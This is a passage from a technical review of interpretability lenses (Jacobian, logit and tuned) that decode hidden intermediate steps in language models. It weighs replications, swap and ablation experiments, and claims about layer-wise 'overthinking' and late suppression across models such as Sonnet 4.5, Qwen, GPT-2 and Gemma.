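The tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) therefore partly determines which thoughts a lens can show. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found these tokens among the lens's top words on ambiguous sentences, including puns and crossword clues. When they pushed the model's state away from the directions for these tokens, it missed some puns and rhymes. The results are preliminary, and such steering can simply damage a model, but they might not have been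 able to notice the pattern with an English-only vocabulary.

A readout also doesn't show how its concepts relate to each other. If it lists "Mars", "Earth" and "larger", the model could be treating either planet as the larger one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that models may organise concepts in ways that a list of words cannot capture.

Some readouts in the useful band are unintelligible. They may be noise from the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues did not measure how common these readouts are, so a reader who skips them cannot know how much of the computation they represent.

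### Qwen, looped models and Olmo

Anthropic sent Nanda an advance draft to review, and Nanda's team used it to test the method on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted a lens on 25 passages and wrote new questions suited to the model. They replicated the results on multilingual and misspelled prompts, both for reading intermediates and for changing them. Swapping concepts also had a weak positive effect on what the model reported thinking of. The layers formed less distinct bands than in Sonnet 4.5.

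The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model. On multi-step factual questions, swapping the direction for the answer always worked better than swapping the direction for the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. Those swaps can't show that Qwen reasoned through the intermediate step. The replication supports the basic method on a second family of models, but results from one model may not carry over to another.

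Wang and Reid applied the method to looped transformers. One of the models they studied, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times and is trained so that the output step can decode the state at the end of each loop. A lens aimed at the end of the final loop showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops. When they fitted a separate lens aimed at the end of each loop, meaningful words appeared from the second loop onward.

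The first lens had failed because the averaged matrix could not preserve concepts when mapping across the boundary between loops. Wang and Reid showed this with a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". They confirmed that the states on both sides of a boundary represented "Italy", yet the concept disappeared when they used the matrix to map one state to the other. Researchers may therefore have to find out which layers a lens can connect in a new architecture.

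In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Dalton fitted one lens to the 7-billion-parameter base model, using 616 sequences, and applied it to that model and three later versions. Because the lens is the same, any difference between readouts must come from the states. But if later training changes how the upper layers respond to a concept, the base model's matrix no longer describes the later model's behaviour. A second lens fitted to the final version would help to separate this change from changes in the states.

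In Dalton's main experiments, simple classifiers could recover the carried digits in addition problems from the model's states, but attempts to change those digits in the states did not reliably change the answer as predicted. Consistent decoding across versions would therefore not show that any version used the decoded information.

### GPT-2 and the advantage of common words

The clearest negative result comes from an independent attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small and medium, which have 124 million and 355 million parameters. The experimenter compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token at each layer, using 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium model, with a virtual tie at the other. A coding error is unlikely to be the cause, because the code reproduced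 the logit lens exactly when the matrix was set to the identity, and the derivatives it computed matched direct measurements.

The first lens used only 30 sequences, compared with the original 1,000. However, ten sequences were enough on Sonnet 4.5, and refitting with 150 barely changed the results on GPT-2 small. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence improved the typical rank in early layers by up to a factor of 20, evidently because the unusual states at those positions had distorted the average. Even then, the logit lens still performed better than the Jacobian lens at every layer.

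The choice of metric matters more. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this a feature because they did not design it to anticipate the output. In an example from Wang and Reid, using Qwen3.6-27B, the lens's top word matched the model's final choice only 2 per cent of the time across a span of 39 layers, but the lens still showed "Italy" from one end of the span to the other. Poor next-token prediction is therefore weak evidence that the lens fails at its intended job.

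The second metric measured how much probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five places ahead. It is harder to dismiss, because the Jacobian lens averages over effects on later positions. The Jacobian lens again did worse at every distance. In GPT-2 small the gap was 8 to 9 nats, a factor of several thousand in probability. In GPT-2 medium it grew from about 5 nats for the next token to about 7 for the fifth. This counts against treating the readouts as forecasts of upcoming text. The implications for hidden steps are less clear, because most upcoming tokens are ordinary words and an intermediate step may never appear in the text.

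A lens also scores better on both metrics if it favours common tokens. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a constant vector, which gives each token the same bonus or penalty on every prompt. These amounts correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing them worsened the logit lens's typical rank at the first layer tested from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, out of about 50,000. Much of the apparent success at that depth had therefore come from the constant. The logit lens still did better at every layer, so token frequency does not explain why the Jacobian lens did worse.

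A further experiment shows that such a metric can be badly misleading. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in the Jacobian matrix, the lens's score improved enough to win at 7 of 11 layers. Yet its output barely depended on the prompt. Across all 60 prompts, it produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries mostly came from two of GPT-2's rogue dimensions.

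A fairer measure compares a concept with words of similar frequency. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) uses such a measure for the Jacobian lens, alongside two rank-based measures. It also warns that percentile ranks hide differences near the top of the list, where first and twenty-fifth place differ by only 0.0001. Comparing matched prompts, as Lee and colleagues did with pictures of dogs and cats, also controls for frequency.

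The GPT-2 results show that the Jacobian lens does not always predict better than the logit lens, at least in small models where the logit lens already works unusually well. Neither metric measured whether the Jacobian lens recovers intermediates in GPT-2. Testing this directly would require questions that GPT-2 can answer only by working out a hidden step, and a model that small may not be able to answer many of them.

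## Tests on questions whose intermediate steps are known

Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on questions with a known intermediate step and counted how often each lens's output included that step. They then altered the model's states to test whether the model relied on the steps the lenses had decoded.

Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to decode the hidden entity in multi-step questions from middle layers, and had redirected the model's answers by patching along the decoded directions. The logit lens alone was therefore enough to suggest that models hold readable intermediate steps. The newer study also compares the lenses on the same states.

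### Six kinds of prompt

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts on which the model should compute a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. They fixed the expected word in advance, chose one position to read, and used only single-token intermediates.

| Kind of prompt | Example of a hidden step | Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | "Mars", in a question about the fourth planet's colour | Modest |
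| Association | A topic that a passage suggests without naming | Modest |
| Multilingual | English "big", when the model answers in Chinese | Substantial |
| Order of operations | 21, in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | Substantial |
| Poetry | The rhyme planned for the next line | Substantial |
| Typo | The word that a misspelling stands for | Substantial |

They count an intermediate as recovered at *k* if it ranks among the top *k* tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the fraction recovered. Any single choice of *k* would be arbitrary, so they plot pass@k against log *k* and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. If an intermediate's best rank at any layer is $r$ and the largest *k* on the plot is $K$, it contributes

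$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}.$$

With a $K$ of 1,000, for example, a best rank of 1 contributes 1, a rank of 10 contributes 0.67 and a rank of 100 contributes 0.33. Moving a word from 100th place to 10th therefore increases its contribution as much as moving it from 10th to first.

Counting a word's best rank across many layers adds very few hits by chance. If 25 layers each ranked 100,000 tokens at random, a given word would reach the top ten in at least one of them about 0.25 per cent of the time. Association is a bigger concern, because "Mars" is more likely than most words to appear in any readout from a prompt about planets. The score does not subtract how often the readout also includes planets that are not needed to answer the question.

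The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens trailed the other two. On association and poetry, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. The next token at the chosen position is a full stop on the association prompts and a line break on the poetry prompts, so a lens that correctly predicts the next token fills its list with punctuation and whitespace. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the tuned lens performs its intended task, but they are a reason for caution when using it to look for hidden steps.

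### Finding the step or predicting the answer

The lenses ranked in the opposite order at predicting the model's own next-token distribution, with the tuned lens best and the Jacobian lens worst through most of the network.

The two goals conflict at the layers that matter here, because a readout that strongly favours "Mars" scores badly when compared with an output that strongly favours "red".

The Mars question illustrates this in Sonnet 4.5. The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison of the lenses on ordinary text.

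| Depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Agreement on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Mostly noise | Mostly noise | Not yet "red" | Top words almost never match |
| 38–58% | "color" | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | Top words still seldom match |
| 62–92% | "Mars", then "red" | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | Jacobian and logit readouts converge, while the tuned lens stays apart |
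| Last few layers | "red" | "red" | "red" | All three agree |

On this prompt, both lenses found "Mars", but only the Jacobian lens found "color", an early sign of what the question asks for. This fits the Jacobian lens's modest lead on multihop prompts. Similarly, when the model had to compute 3² − 2 internally, both lenses gave "nine" and then "seven", but only the Jacobian lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers below. The gap was much wider on a protein sequence and on a face drawn in text characters, where the logit lens returned mostly noise throughout. Gurnee and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate how the other lenses fail, so the examples don't show how often such failures happen.

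The second row also shows that comparing lenses by their geometry can mislead, because two lenses can have broadly similar directions and still rank different words at the top. Between 38 and 58 per cent of depth, the average cosine similarity between the Jacobian and logit directions for the same token rises from near zero to about 0.7, but the readouts remain almost as different as before.

### Removing a concept and exchanging it

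None of this shows that the model used "Mars". To test that, Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses through interventions, using the direction each lens assigns to each token.

Ablation removes the state's component along one such direction. With $\hat v$ for the direction scaled to length 1,

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

The swap works with two directions, $v_s$ for the concept to take out and $v_t$ for the one to put in. Let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ be the matrix with these as its columns. Then

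$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where the pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ finds how much of each direction the state contains, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. Everything at right angles to both directions stays as it was.

The pseudoinverse matters because the directions for related concepts overlap. For example, suppose the state is (5, 0, 2), the direction for "Mars" is (1, 0, 0), and the direction for "Neptune" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The state contains five units of Mars, no Neptune, and something unrelated in the third coordinate. Ablating Mars leaves (0, 0, 2), which also lowers the inner product with "Neptune" from 3 to 0, so it removes what the two planets have in common. The swap changes the amounts from (5, 0) to (0, 5) and gives (3, 4, 2), which contains five units of Neptune and keeps the shared part.

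On multihop prompts, ablating the Jacobian direction for the intermediate answer changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the logit or tuned direction. In all three Claude models tested, swaps along Jacobian directions also produced the predicted answer substantially more often than swaps along the other two. For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" normally leads to "8", but when the swap replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6". On 50 two-step factual questions, with the replacement drawn at random from the same category, the Jacobian swap produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

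In a broader ablation, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model needs these directions. At every position, they removed the ten most active lens directions across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near-perfect to near zero. It barely affected multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification, and most next-word predictions on ordinary text changed much less than answers to the two-step questions. On a school mathematics benchmark, accuracy fell far less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, as expected if the written steps replaced ones it would otherwise have held internally.

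### Which part of a concept's vector matters

Gurnee and colleagues also used swaps to test verbal report. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In one run with Sonnet 4.5, the item was soccer, but the model answered "Rugby" after they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, the swaps brought the new item into the model's top five outputs 88 per cent of the time.

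That result is less impressive because each lens direction is by definition one that tends to make the model say its word. So they also built a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the model's state just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average state over 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space part, made from 16 lens directions, and the remainder, and rescaled every edit to the same size. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

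They repeated the experiment on 90 two-step questions, computing each vector by averaging states over prompts that imply the same intermediate step through different clues. The J-space part, made from 25 directions, typically explained 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

| What they swapped | Verbal report: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: predicted answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
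| Lens directions alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with re-entry blocked | 0% | 6% |

Later layers might detect the concept in the remainder and write it back along the lens directions. To prevent this, the experimenters held the relevant lens coordinates at their values from the unaltered run, and the last row shows the result.

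The zero for verbal report is weaker evidence than it looks. Gurnee and colleagues describe the block as covering every position and layer. In the last few layers, a word's lens direction nearly coincides with its output direction, so holding that coordinate fixed nearly fixes the word's score. The fall from 28 to 6 per cent on two-step questions is more informative, because the block holds the coordinates for the intermediate, such as "China", while the experiment measures a different word, such as "Beijing". It is still imperfect evidence, because the blocked directions include every word in the intermediate's J-space part, which could sometimes include the answer.

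### Did the model go through France?

A swap of the intermediate might produce the right new answer even if the model never took the intermediate step. Nanda gives the example "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might detect a general "Frenchness" and, in parallel, notice that the question wants a capital city. Adding the two would give the answer directly:

$$\text{Paris} \approx \text{French} + \text{capital}, \qquad \text{France} \approx \text{French} + \text{country}.$$

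Swapping France for Japan subtracts French + country and adds Japanese + country. The country parts cancel, and adding the remainder, Japanese − French, to Paris gives Tokyo. The experiment succeeds even though the model never identified a country and looked up its capital. A simpler alternative explanation is that the directions for "France" and "Paris" happen to be similar, so swapping one partly swaps the other.

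If either explanation were right, swapping the answer, "Paris", should work about as well as swapping the intermediate, "France", and at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swaps of the intermediate took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, and they were considerably more effective in the layers between those two points. Nanda thinks this counts against both explanations, and for Sonnet 4.5 it does, though the timing was measured only on trials where the swap succeeded. In Nanda's replication on Qwen, answer swaps always worked better, so neither explanation is ruled out for that model.

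Gurnee and colleagues also applied one fixed swap, replacing France with China, to prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the Chinese answer each time. That looks like a single concept feeding many different computations, but a general "Frenchness" would produce the same result, so the country experiments can't distinguish the two by themselves. Swaps also generalised unevenly. Across sixteen such functions, they succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words.

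Arithmetic gives cleaner evidence, because the same replacement number can lead to different answers depending on which step it replaces. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 passes through 21 and then 42. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7). A fixed similarity between number directions can't easily explain both results. Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition apparently happens outside the directions the lens uses.

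The poetry example is also difficult for the rival explanations to account for. Sonnet 4.5 planned to end a line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When an intervention replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the model wrote "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed from "coming" to "morning", so the model must have chosen it to suit the new ending. However, neither this result nor the arithmetic one replicated on Qwen.

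### Changing the answer through an idle pathway

More generally, intervening on a direction may control the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction for that purpose. The experiment will look the same whether or not the model normally uses it.

A model with two-number states shows how. The second coordinate is 1 when the planet is Mars and −1 when it is Neptune. The first coordinate is 0 on every ordinary prompt. Later layers compute

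$$s = 2a + b$$

from a state $(a, b)$, and the model answers "red" if $s$ is positive and "blue" if it is negative. In ordinary use, only $b$ matters. But the derivative of $s$ is (2, 1), so a direction found from derivatives gives the idle coordinate twice the weight of the working one.

Reversing the Mars state's component along that direction changes the state from (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.6). $s$ falls from 1 to −1, and the model answers "blue", as the experimenter predicted. But 1.6 of the 2-point fall comes from the first coordinate, which never changes in ordinary runs. The readout was correct, since the inner product with (2, 1) is positive for Mars and negative for Neptune, but the intervention gives the wrong idea of how the model works.

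The same doubt applies to the comparison between the J-space part and the remainder. The vector that really distinguishes the planets, (0, 1), splits into (0.4, 0.2) along the derivative and a remainder of (−0.4, 0.8). The first piece has only a fifth of the squared length, but it produces the whole effect on $s$, and the remainder has no effect. This follows from how the split is made, whichever coordinate the model uses, so we might see a gap like the one between 59 and 5 per cent for verbal report anyway. This is less of a problem for two-step questions, because the lens direction for "China" comes from its average effect on the word "China", while the experiment measures its effect on a different word.

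One reply is that this worry would apply to nearly any useful direction, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them have some part along which states hardly vary. Finding such a part therefore doesn't make the whole result an illusion. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much of a given effect is real.

A better reply is to intervene with changes that occur naturally. In the example, the difference between the average Mars state and the average Neptune state is (0, 2), which doesn't change the idle coordinate. Gurnee and colleagues did this for arithmetic in Opus 4.5, adding the difference between average states to turn one intermediate value into another. Changing 21 affected the answer at around 71 per cent of depth and changing 42 at around 79 per cent, the same depths at which each number reached the top of the Jacobian lens readout. Nanda thinks this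 agreement rules out many spurious explanations, because the intervention doesn't use the lens. The agreement supports what the lens displayed, but it is weaker evidence that the lens's own directions are the right ones to edit.

### Copying real states in Gemma

Copying a whole state from another prompt also avoids combinations of coordinates that the model never produces at that position. *MicroLens* uses such copies as an upper bound for lens swaps in Gemma-3-4B. Each prompt gives five examples and then names a country or a product, and the model has to supply the country's capital or the company that makes the product.

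| Edit at the country's or product's own position | Country to capital | Product to company |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian swap, at its best layer | 73% | 45% |
| Logit lens swap, at the same layer | 2% | 16% |
| Random edit of the same size | 0% | 1% |
| Copying the whole state | 99% | 95% |

On a separate set of 20 pairs, Jacobian swaps were 79 and 62 per cent as effective as copying at the same layer, though they moved the state by only 1 to 5 per cent of its length. This is good independent evidence for the Jacobian directions on facts about named things.

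The swaps almost never worked on antonyms or English-to-French translation with either lens. Copying the whole state still succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time, so the state held the word in a form that the lens direction didn't capture. The lens also ranked these words poorly at their own positions in early layers, and it did worse on words with more dictionary senses. *MicroLens* attributes this to averaging, because a name has much the same effect in every text, whereas the effect of "flat", which has 24 senses, depends on the context.

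Jacobian directions don't have a larger causal effect for every kind of edit, so any claim that they do must specify the edit and where it is made. When the aim was only to make the last position output a chosen word, adding the logit lens direction worked for at least 90 per cent of items from layers 6 to 8 onward. The Jacobian direction didn't reach that rate until between layers 22 and 30, depending on the task.

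The most important result for interpreting lens readouts comes from questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The Jacobian lens shows "Texas" both at "Dallas" and at the final position, where the model is about to answer. Swapping the state or country at the city's position could redirect the answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time, but the model did not use this intermediate step at the final position. The readouts alone do not show at which position the model uses it.

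This also limits what we can conclude from Gurnee and colleagues' swaps. They exchanged the intermediate at every position at once, so a successful swap shows that the model used the concept somewhere, but not that it used the "Mars" that the lens displayed at the end of the prompt.

### Why the tuned lens passed its own causal tests

The weak ablation results for the tuned lens are compatible with Belrose and colleagues' finding that the directions with the most influence on that lens also had a strong influence on the model, because the experiments tested different things.

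Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens as a whole depends on directions that matter to the model, whatever words the lens attaches to them. Gurnee and colleagues tested the direction that the lens attaches to one particular word. The lens can pass the first test and fail the second if it draws on the right information but labels it with the wrong word. For example, if the translator has learned to turn the model's Mars direction into "red", the lens relies on a direction the model uses and passes the first test. But the lens must then assign a different direction to "Mars", and removing that direction leaves most of the model's representation of Mars in place.

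The settings also differ, since the earlier tests used small Pythia models and ordinary text, where the next word rarely depends on an unstated intermediate step. On multihop prompts, the tuned directions did about as badly as the logit lens's, so the result doesn't show that training made the directions worse.

### Evidence from other researchers

Most of the evidence for the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from its developers, who chose the prompts and tested their own company's models. They have published the prompts and code, so others can check the comparison, but independent results so far cover only parts of it.

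Nanda's team reproduced the multilingual and misspelling results on Qwen. They also tried association prompts, where the scores looked poor. Nanda still counts this as a success, arguing that the test accepted only one correct word per prompt and that related words ranked much higher than others. That may be fair, but Nanda made this judgement after seeing the readouts, and fixing the target word in advance is meant to avoid such judgements.

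*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares how well the Jacobian and logit lenses find correct words that Minerva-7B suppresses in its answers. The Jacobian lens found slightly more in every band of layers: 14 against 12 in the earliest, 23 against 20 and 25 against 21 in the middle bands, and 17 against 15 in the last. In one comparison, the four words that only the Jacobian lens found ranked 8th or 9th with that lens and 17th to 21st with the logit lens, so the difference would have disappeared with a cut-off at 25 instead of 10. The paper also calls the automatic verdict of its causal step unreliable, so it supports the Jacobian lens only for reading. *MicroLens* also finds a small advantage for the Jacobian lens, which shows answers a layer or two earlier than the logit lens.

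These tests all use single-token intermediates. Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on 126 multihop prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens. It worked well on single tokens, but its performance dropped sharply as the intermediates got longer, for both reading and swapping. Benchmarks restricted to single tokens therefore overstate how much of a model's reasoning the lens can recover.

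*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* provides the largest independent benchmark, with 2,400 fill-in questions tested on five open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. In one question, the intermediate step is "black hole" and the answer is "event horizon", but the Jacobian lens shows only "black", in eighth place. The paper's method, Concept Lens, treats such tokens as possible first words and has the model complete them into phrases. It then scores each phrase by how closely its representation matches the hidden state being decoded.

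| Method | Correct phrase in the top ten, averaged over five models |
|---|---|
| Concept Lens built on the Jacobian lens | 36.6% |
| Concept Lens built on the R-lens | 54.5% |
| Template lens | 21.7% |

Most failures happened because the method never proposed the right phrase. When the researchers added that phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten 80.2 to 98.8 per cent of the time. The states therefore seem to contain a good deal of information about multi-token steps that a list of single tokens leaves out. The method could overstate what the states contain, since the model sees the question while proposing phrases and could work out the missing concept from the question. Scoring limits this risk by comparing each phrase with the original state and ignoring how likely the model was to propose it.

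The benchmark doesn't include the logit or tuned lens, so it can't confirm how the two originally ranked against the Jacobian lens. Its results suggest that the ordinary Jacobian lens is far from the best decoder available. The R-lens, which changes only how the matrix is computed, raised the success rate by about half.

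## What changes from layer to layer say about how an answer was reached

If "Paris" rises in the readouts for ten layers and then falls, the conclusion that the model considered Paris and changed its mind is an inference from the readouts. Researchers have also inferred from such trajectories that models settle on an answer at a certain depth, that later layers spoil answers that were right in the middle layers, and that multilingual models think in English. Each claim combines an observation about readouts with an inference about the model, and using another decoder or an intervention can sometimes separate the observation from the inference.

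### When does a model decide?

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" defines a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top word in the readout stops changing. If the top word is "the" for eight layers, "blue" for four and "red" from then on, the prediction depth is 12. The paper proposes prediction depth as a measure of difficulty, on the idea that harder prompts need more layers.

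To test this, they compared prediction depth in Pythia 12B with how late in training the model settled on its answer to each question. With the tuned lens, the two were positively correlated on all eleven tasks, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. The logit lens gave different results on some tasks. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. Both lenses were applied to the same states of the same model, so the choice of decoder determined whether hard questions appeared to settle late or early.

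In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) use the tuned lens to give a more detailed account, which they call "guess-then-refine". After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the lens ranked one of the ten most common tokens first on more than 75 per cent of Wikipedia passages, but the model's final prediction was one of those tokens only about a third of the time. About 80 per cent of these early top-ranked tokens had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers guess common tokens because they have gathered little context, and that later layers refine the guesses.

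The logit lens shows nearly the opposite, with mostly rare tokens at the top in early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing at that depth. They are probably right, because most of the vocabulary is rare, so a noisy readout will usually land on a rare token. But the logit lens's failure doesn't show that the tuned lens's top word is the model's guess. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so if it is fitted to states that carry little usable information, or even to pure noise, the best it can do is output the average over all texts, with the most common words on top.

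They ran two checks for this kind of bias. In the first, the lens's average probability for each token matched the model's final average, so the lens was not inflating common words, but a lens that always returned that average would also pass. In the second, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top word in early layers. The second result is stronger evidence against bias, but bias could still explain it if common words have similar output vectors, because a lens that learns to favour "of" and "and" would then raise "the" as well.

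The same problem affects the claim that easy words settle early. Words like "the" first reached the top of the lens's ranking around layer 5 on average, compared with roughly layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But a lens that ranked "the" first on every prompt would also appear to find it immediately whenever the model's final output was "the". To test the claim, we would need to know how often "the" ranks first at layer 5 when the model outputs a different word.

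The best evidence from Gupta and colleagues comes from an experiment that moves states between prompts without using a lens. They took the state at the answer position from a sentiment question, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and put it into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. In Pythia 6.9B, the model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers. In three of four models, the switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers at the top. In Llama 3 8B, the lens did not show the switch, partly because it ranked "neutral", which wasn't an option, near the top.

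The change at that depth shows when the answer position has received information about the kind of answer required, but the experiment doesn't show when the model chose B over A. Testing that would require exchanging states between prompts whose answers differ only in the letter.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, came close to doing this with Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They used reading-comprehension questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, and copied the last position's state from the successful run into the failing one. Accuracy was 22 per cent when they copied the state at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. States from a different question never did better than chance. This is good evidence that the answer arrives at the last position at a particular depth, though the model may have worked it out earlier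 at another position.

### Do later layers spoil a right answer?

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) introduced the idea that models "overthink". They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with consistently swapped labels, then asked for the label of a new item. In GPT-J, accuracy with correct and incorrect labels was similar up to about layer 13 and then diverged. With incorrect labels, the logit lens at layer 16 was more accurate than the full model on all but one dataset.

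The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy over 14 datasets when the researchers set parts of the layers after 16 to zero.

| What they removed after layer 16 | Swapped labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention and MLPs | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Late attention therefore causes most of the drop in accuracy in GPT-J, apparently by copying labels from the false examples. The effect was much weaker in GPT-NeoX, where removing all the late layers raised accuracy by less than one point. The tuned lens's developers later found the same rise and fall in BLOOM and GPT-Neo models that the logit lens could not decode, so the pattern doesn't depend on one decoder.

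Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model "knows" the right answer and then outputs the wrong one, but their accuracy results don't establish this. Their measure compares a label's probability with its median over the dataset. A layer could rank "positive" first on every prompt and still score well, provided it gave "positive" a somewhat higher probability on the positive items. The middle layers therefore carry information about the right label but don't necessarily rank it first. Consistently swapped labels also arguably define a new task, which the late layers correctly pick up. This could explain only part of the late layers' effect on accuracy, because the middle layers also beat the full model when the example labels were random and there was no rule to learn.

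In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to count letters, such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". The answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than chance. Yet simple classifiers could recover the correct count from the state at the end of the word with over 80 per cent accuracy at most layers. With the logit lens, the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the right one widened sharply in the last layers. The paper concludes that late components suppress a correct count.

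The lens result doesn't show this. Datta and colleagues ran that analysis only on prompts the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the end. The logit lens gives digits almost no probability in the middle layers, so the gap starts near zero and must grow in later layers. Suppose a middle layer gives "1" and "2" a probability of 0.1 per cent each, and the output gives them 60 and 25 per cent. The gap grows by 35 points, but the correct answer, "2", has not been suppressed, since it has become 250 times more likely.

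Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to almost every question. Late layers that favour "1" would therefore seem to suppress the correct answer when the count is two and support it when the count is one, without any counting in either case. The classifiers don't settle the matter either. Datta and colleagues ruled out memorisation by testing them on new words, but a classifier might still compute the count itself from traces of the word's spelling. Activation patching found a late attention head with a negative effect, though the researchers acknowledge that patching isolates suppression less precisely than the lens does.

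Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, shows how much the missing comparison with successes can matter. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious word. One theory was that the model fails because it attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". It did so in 90 per cent of failures but also in 93 per cent of successes, so this pattern alone does not explain the failures.

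When the model was told not to say a word it would otherwise almost certainly have said, the logit lens gave that word almost no probability until layer 22 of 28. The word then became likely whether or not the model went on to obey. Its average probability ended at 0.86 when the model failed, but peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22 when it succeeded. Overthinking produces the same rise and fall in the probability of an obvious answer, but here the late drop reflects the model following its instruction.

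Rana also replaced the state at the answer position with the one from a run without the instruction. Doing this at any layer up to 17 made no difference, because later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. When the model had obeyed the instruction, replacing the state at the second-to-last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24. The effect was larger at the last layer, but replacing the state there just reproduces the other run's output. So the decoder did not cause the late drop in the word's probability.

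Late layers also sometimes appear to improve an answer. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three models whether news articles were real or fake. The logit lens showed that confidence rose above accuracy in the upper layers and came back down in the last few. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B finished with 87 per cent accuracy and an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.6 points. When the articles were rewritten to imitate well-known newspapers or tabloids, accuracy collapsed but confidence stayed high.

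The results at the last layer are the model's real output, so they don't depend on the lens. The lens does affect the overshoot, because a logit lens can give very high probability to content that later layers easily outweigh. Running a tuned lens on the same articles would help show whether the model was ever overconfident in its middle layers.

### What one component's contribution leaves out

Direct logit attribution shows which components raised or lowered a word's logit by decoding only what each one adds to the residual stream. On questions where the forbidden word was very likely, Rana found that the last MLP added 12.4 to that word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while the last attention block subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes.

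These figures are for the forbidden word alone. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a component that added 12.4 to *every* word's logit would not change the model's probabilities. The difference between the logits of the forbidden word and its strongest alternative would be more informative.

Earlier layers pose a bigger difficulty because later components can respond to what an earlier one wrote. In the made-up example below, component A adds 4 to the logit for "red", component B comes later, and everything else adds 1. With erasure, B removes what A wrote. With self-repair, B does nothing unless A is missing, in which case it makes up most of the loss.

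| | A adds | B adds | Logit for "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, normal run | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| Erasure, A removed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-repair, normal run | 4 | 0 | 5 |
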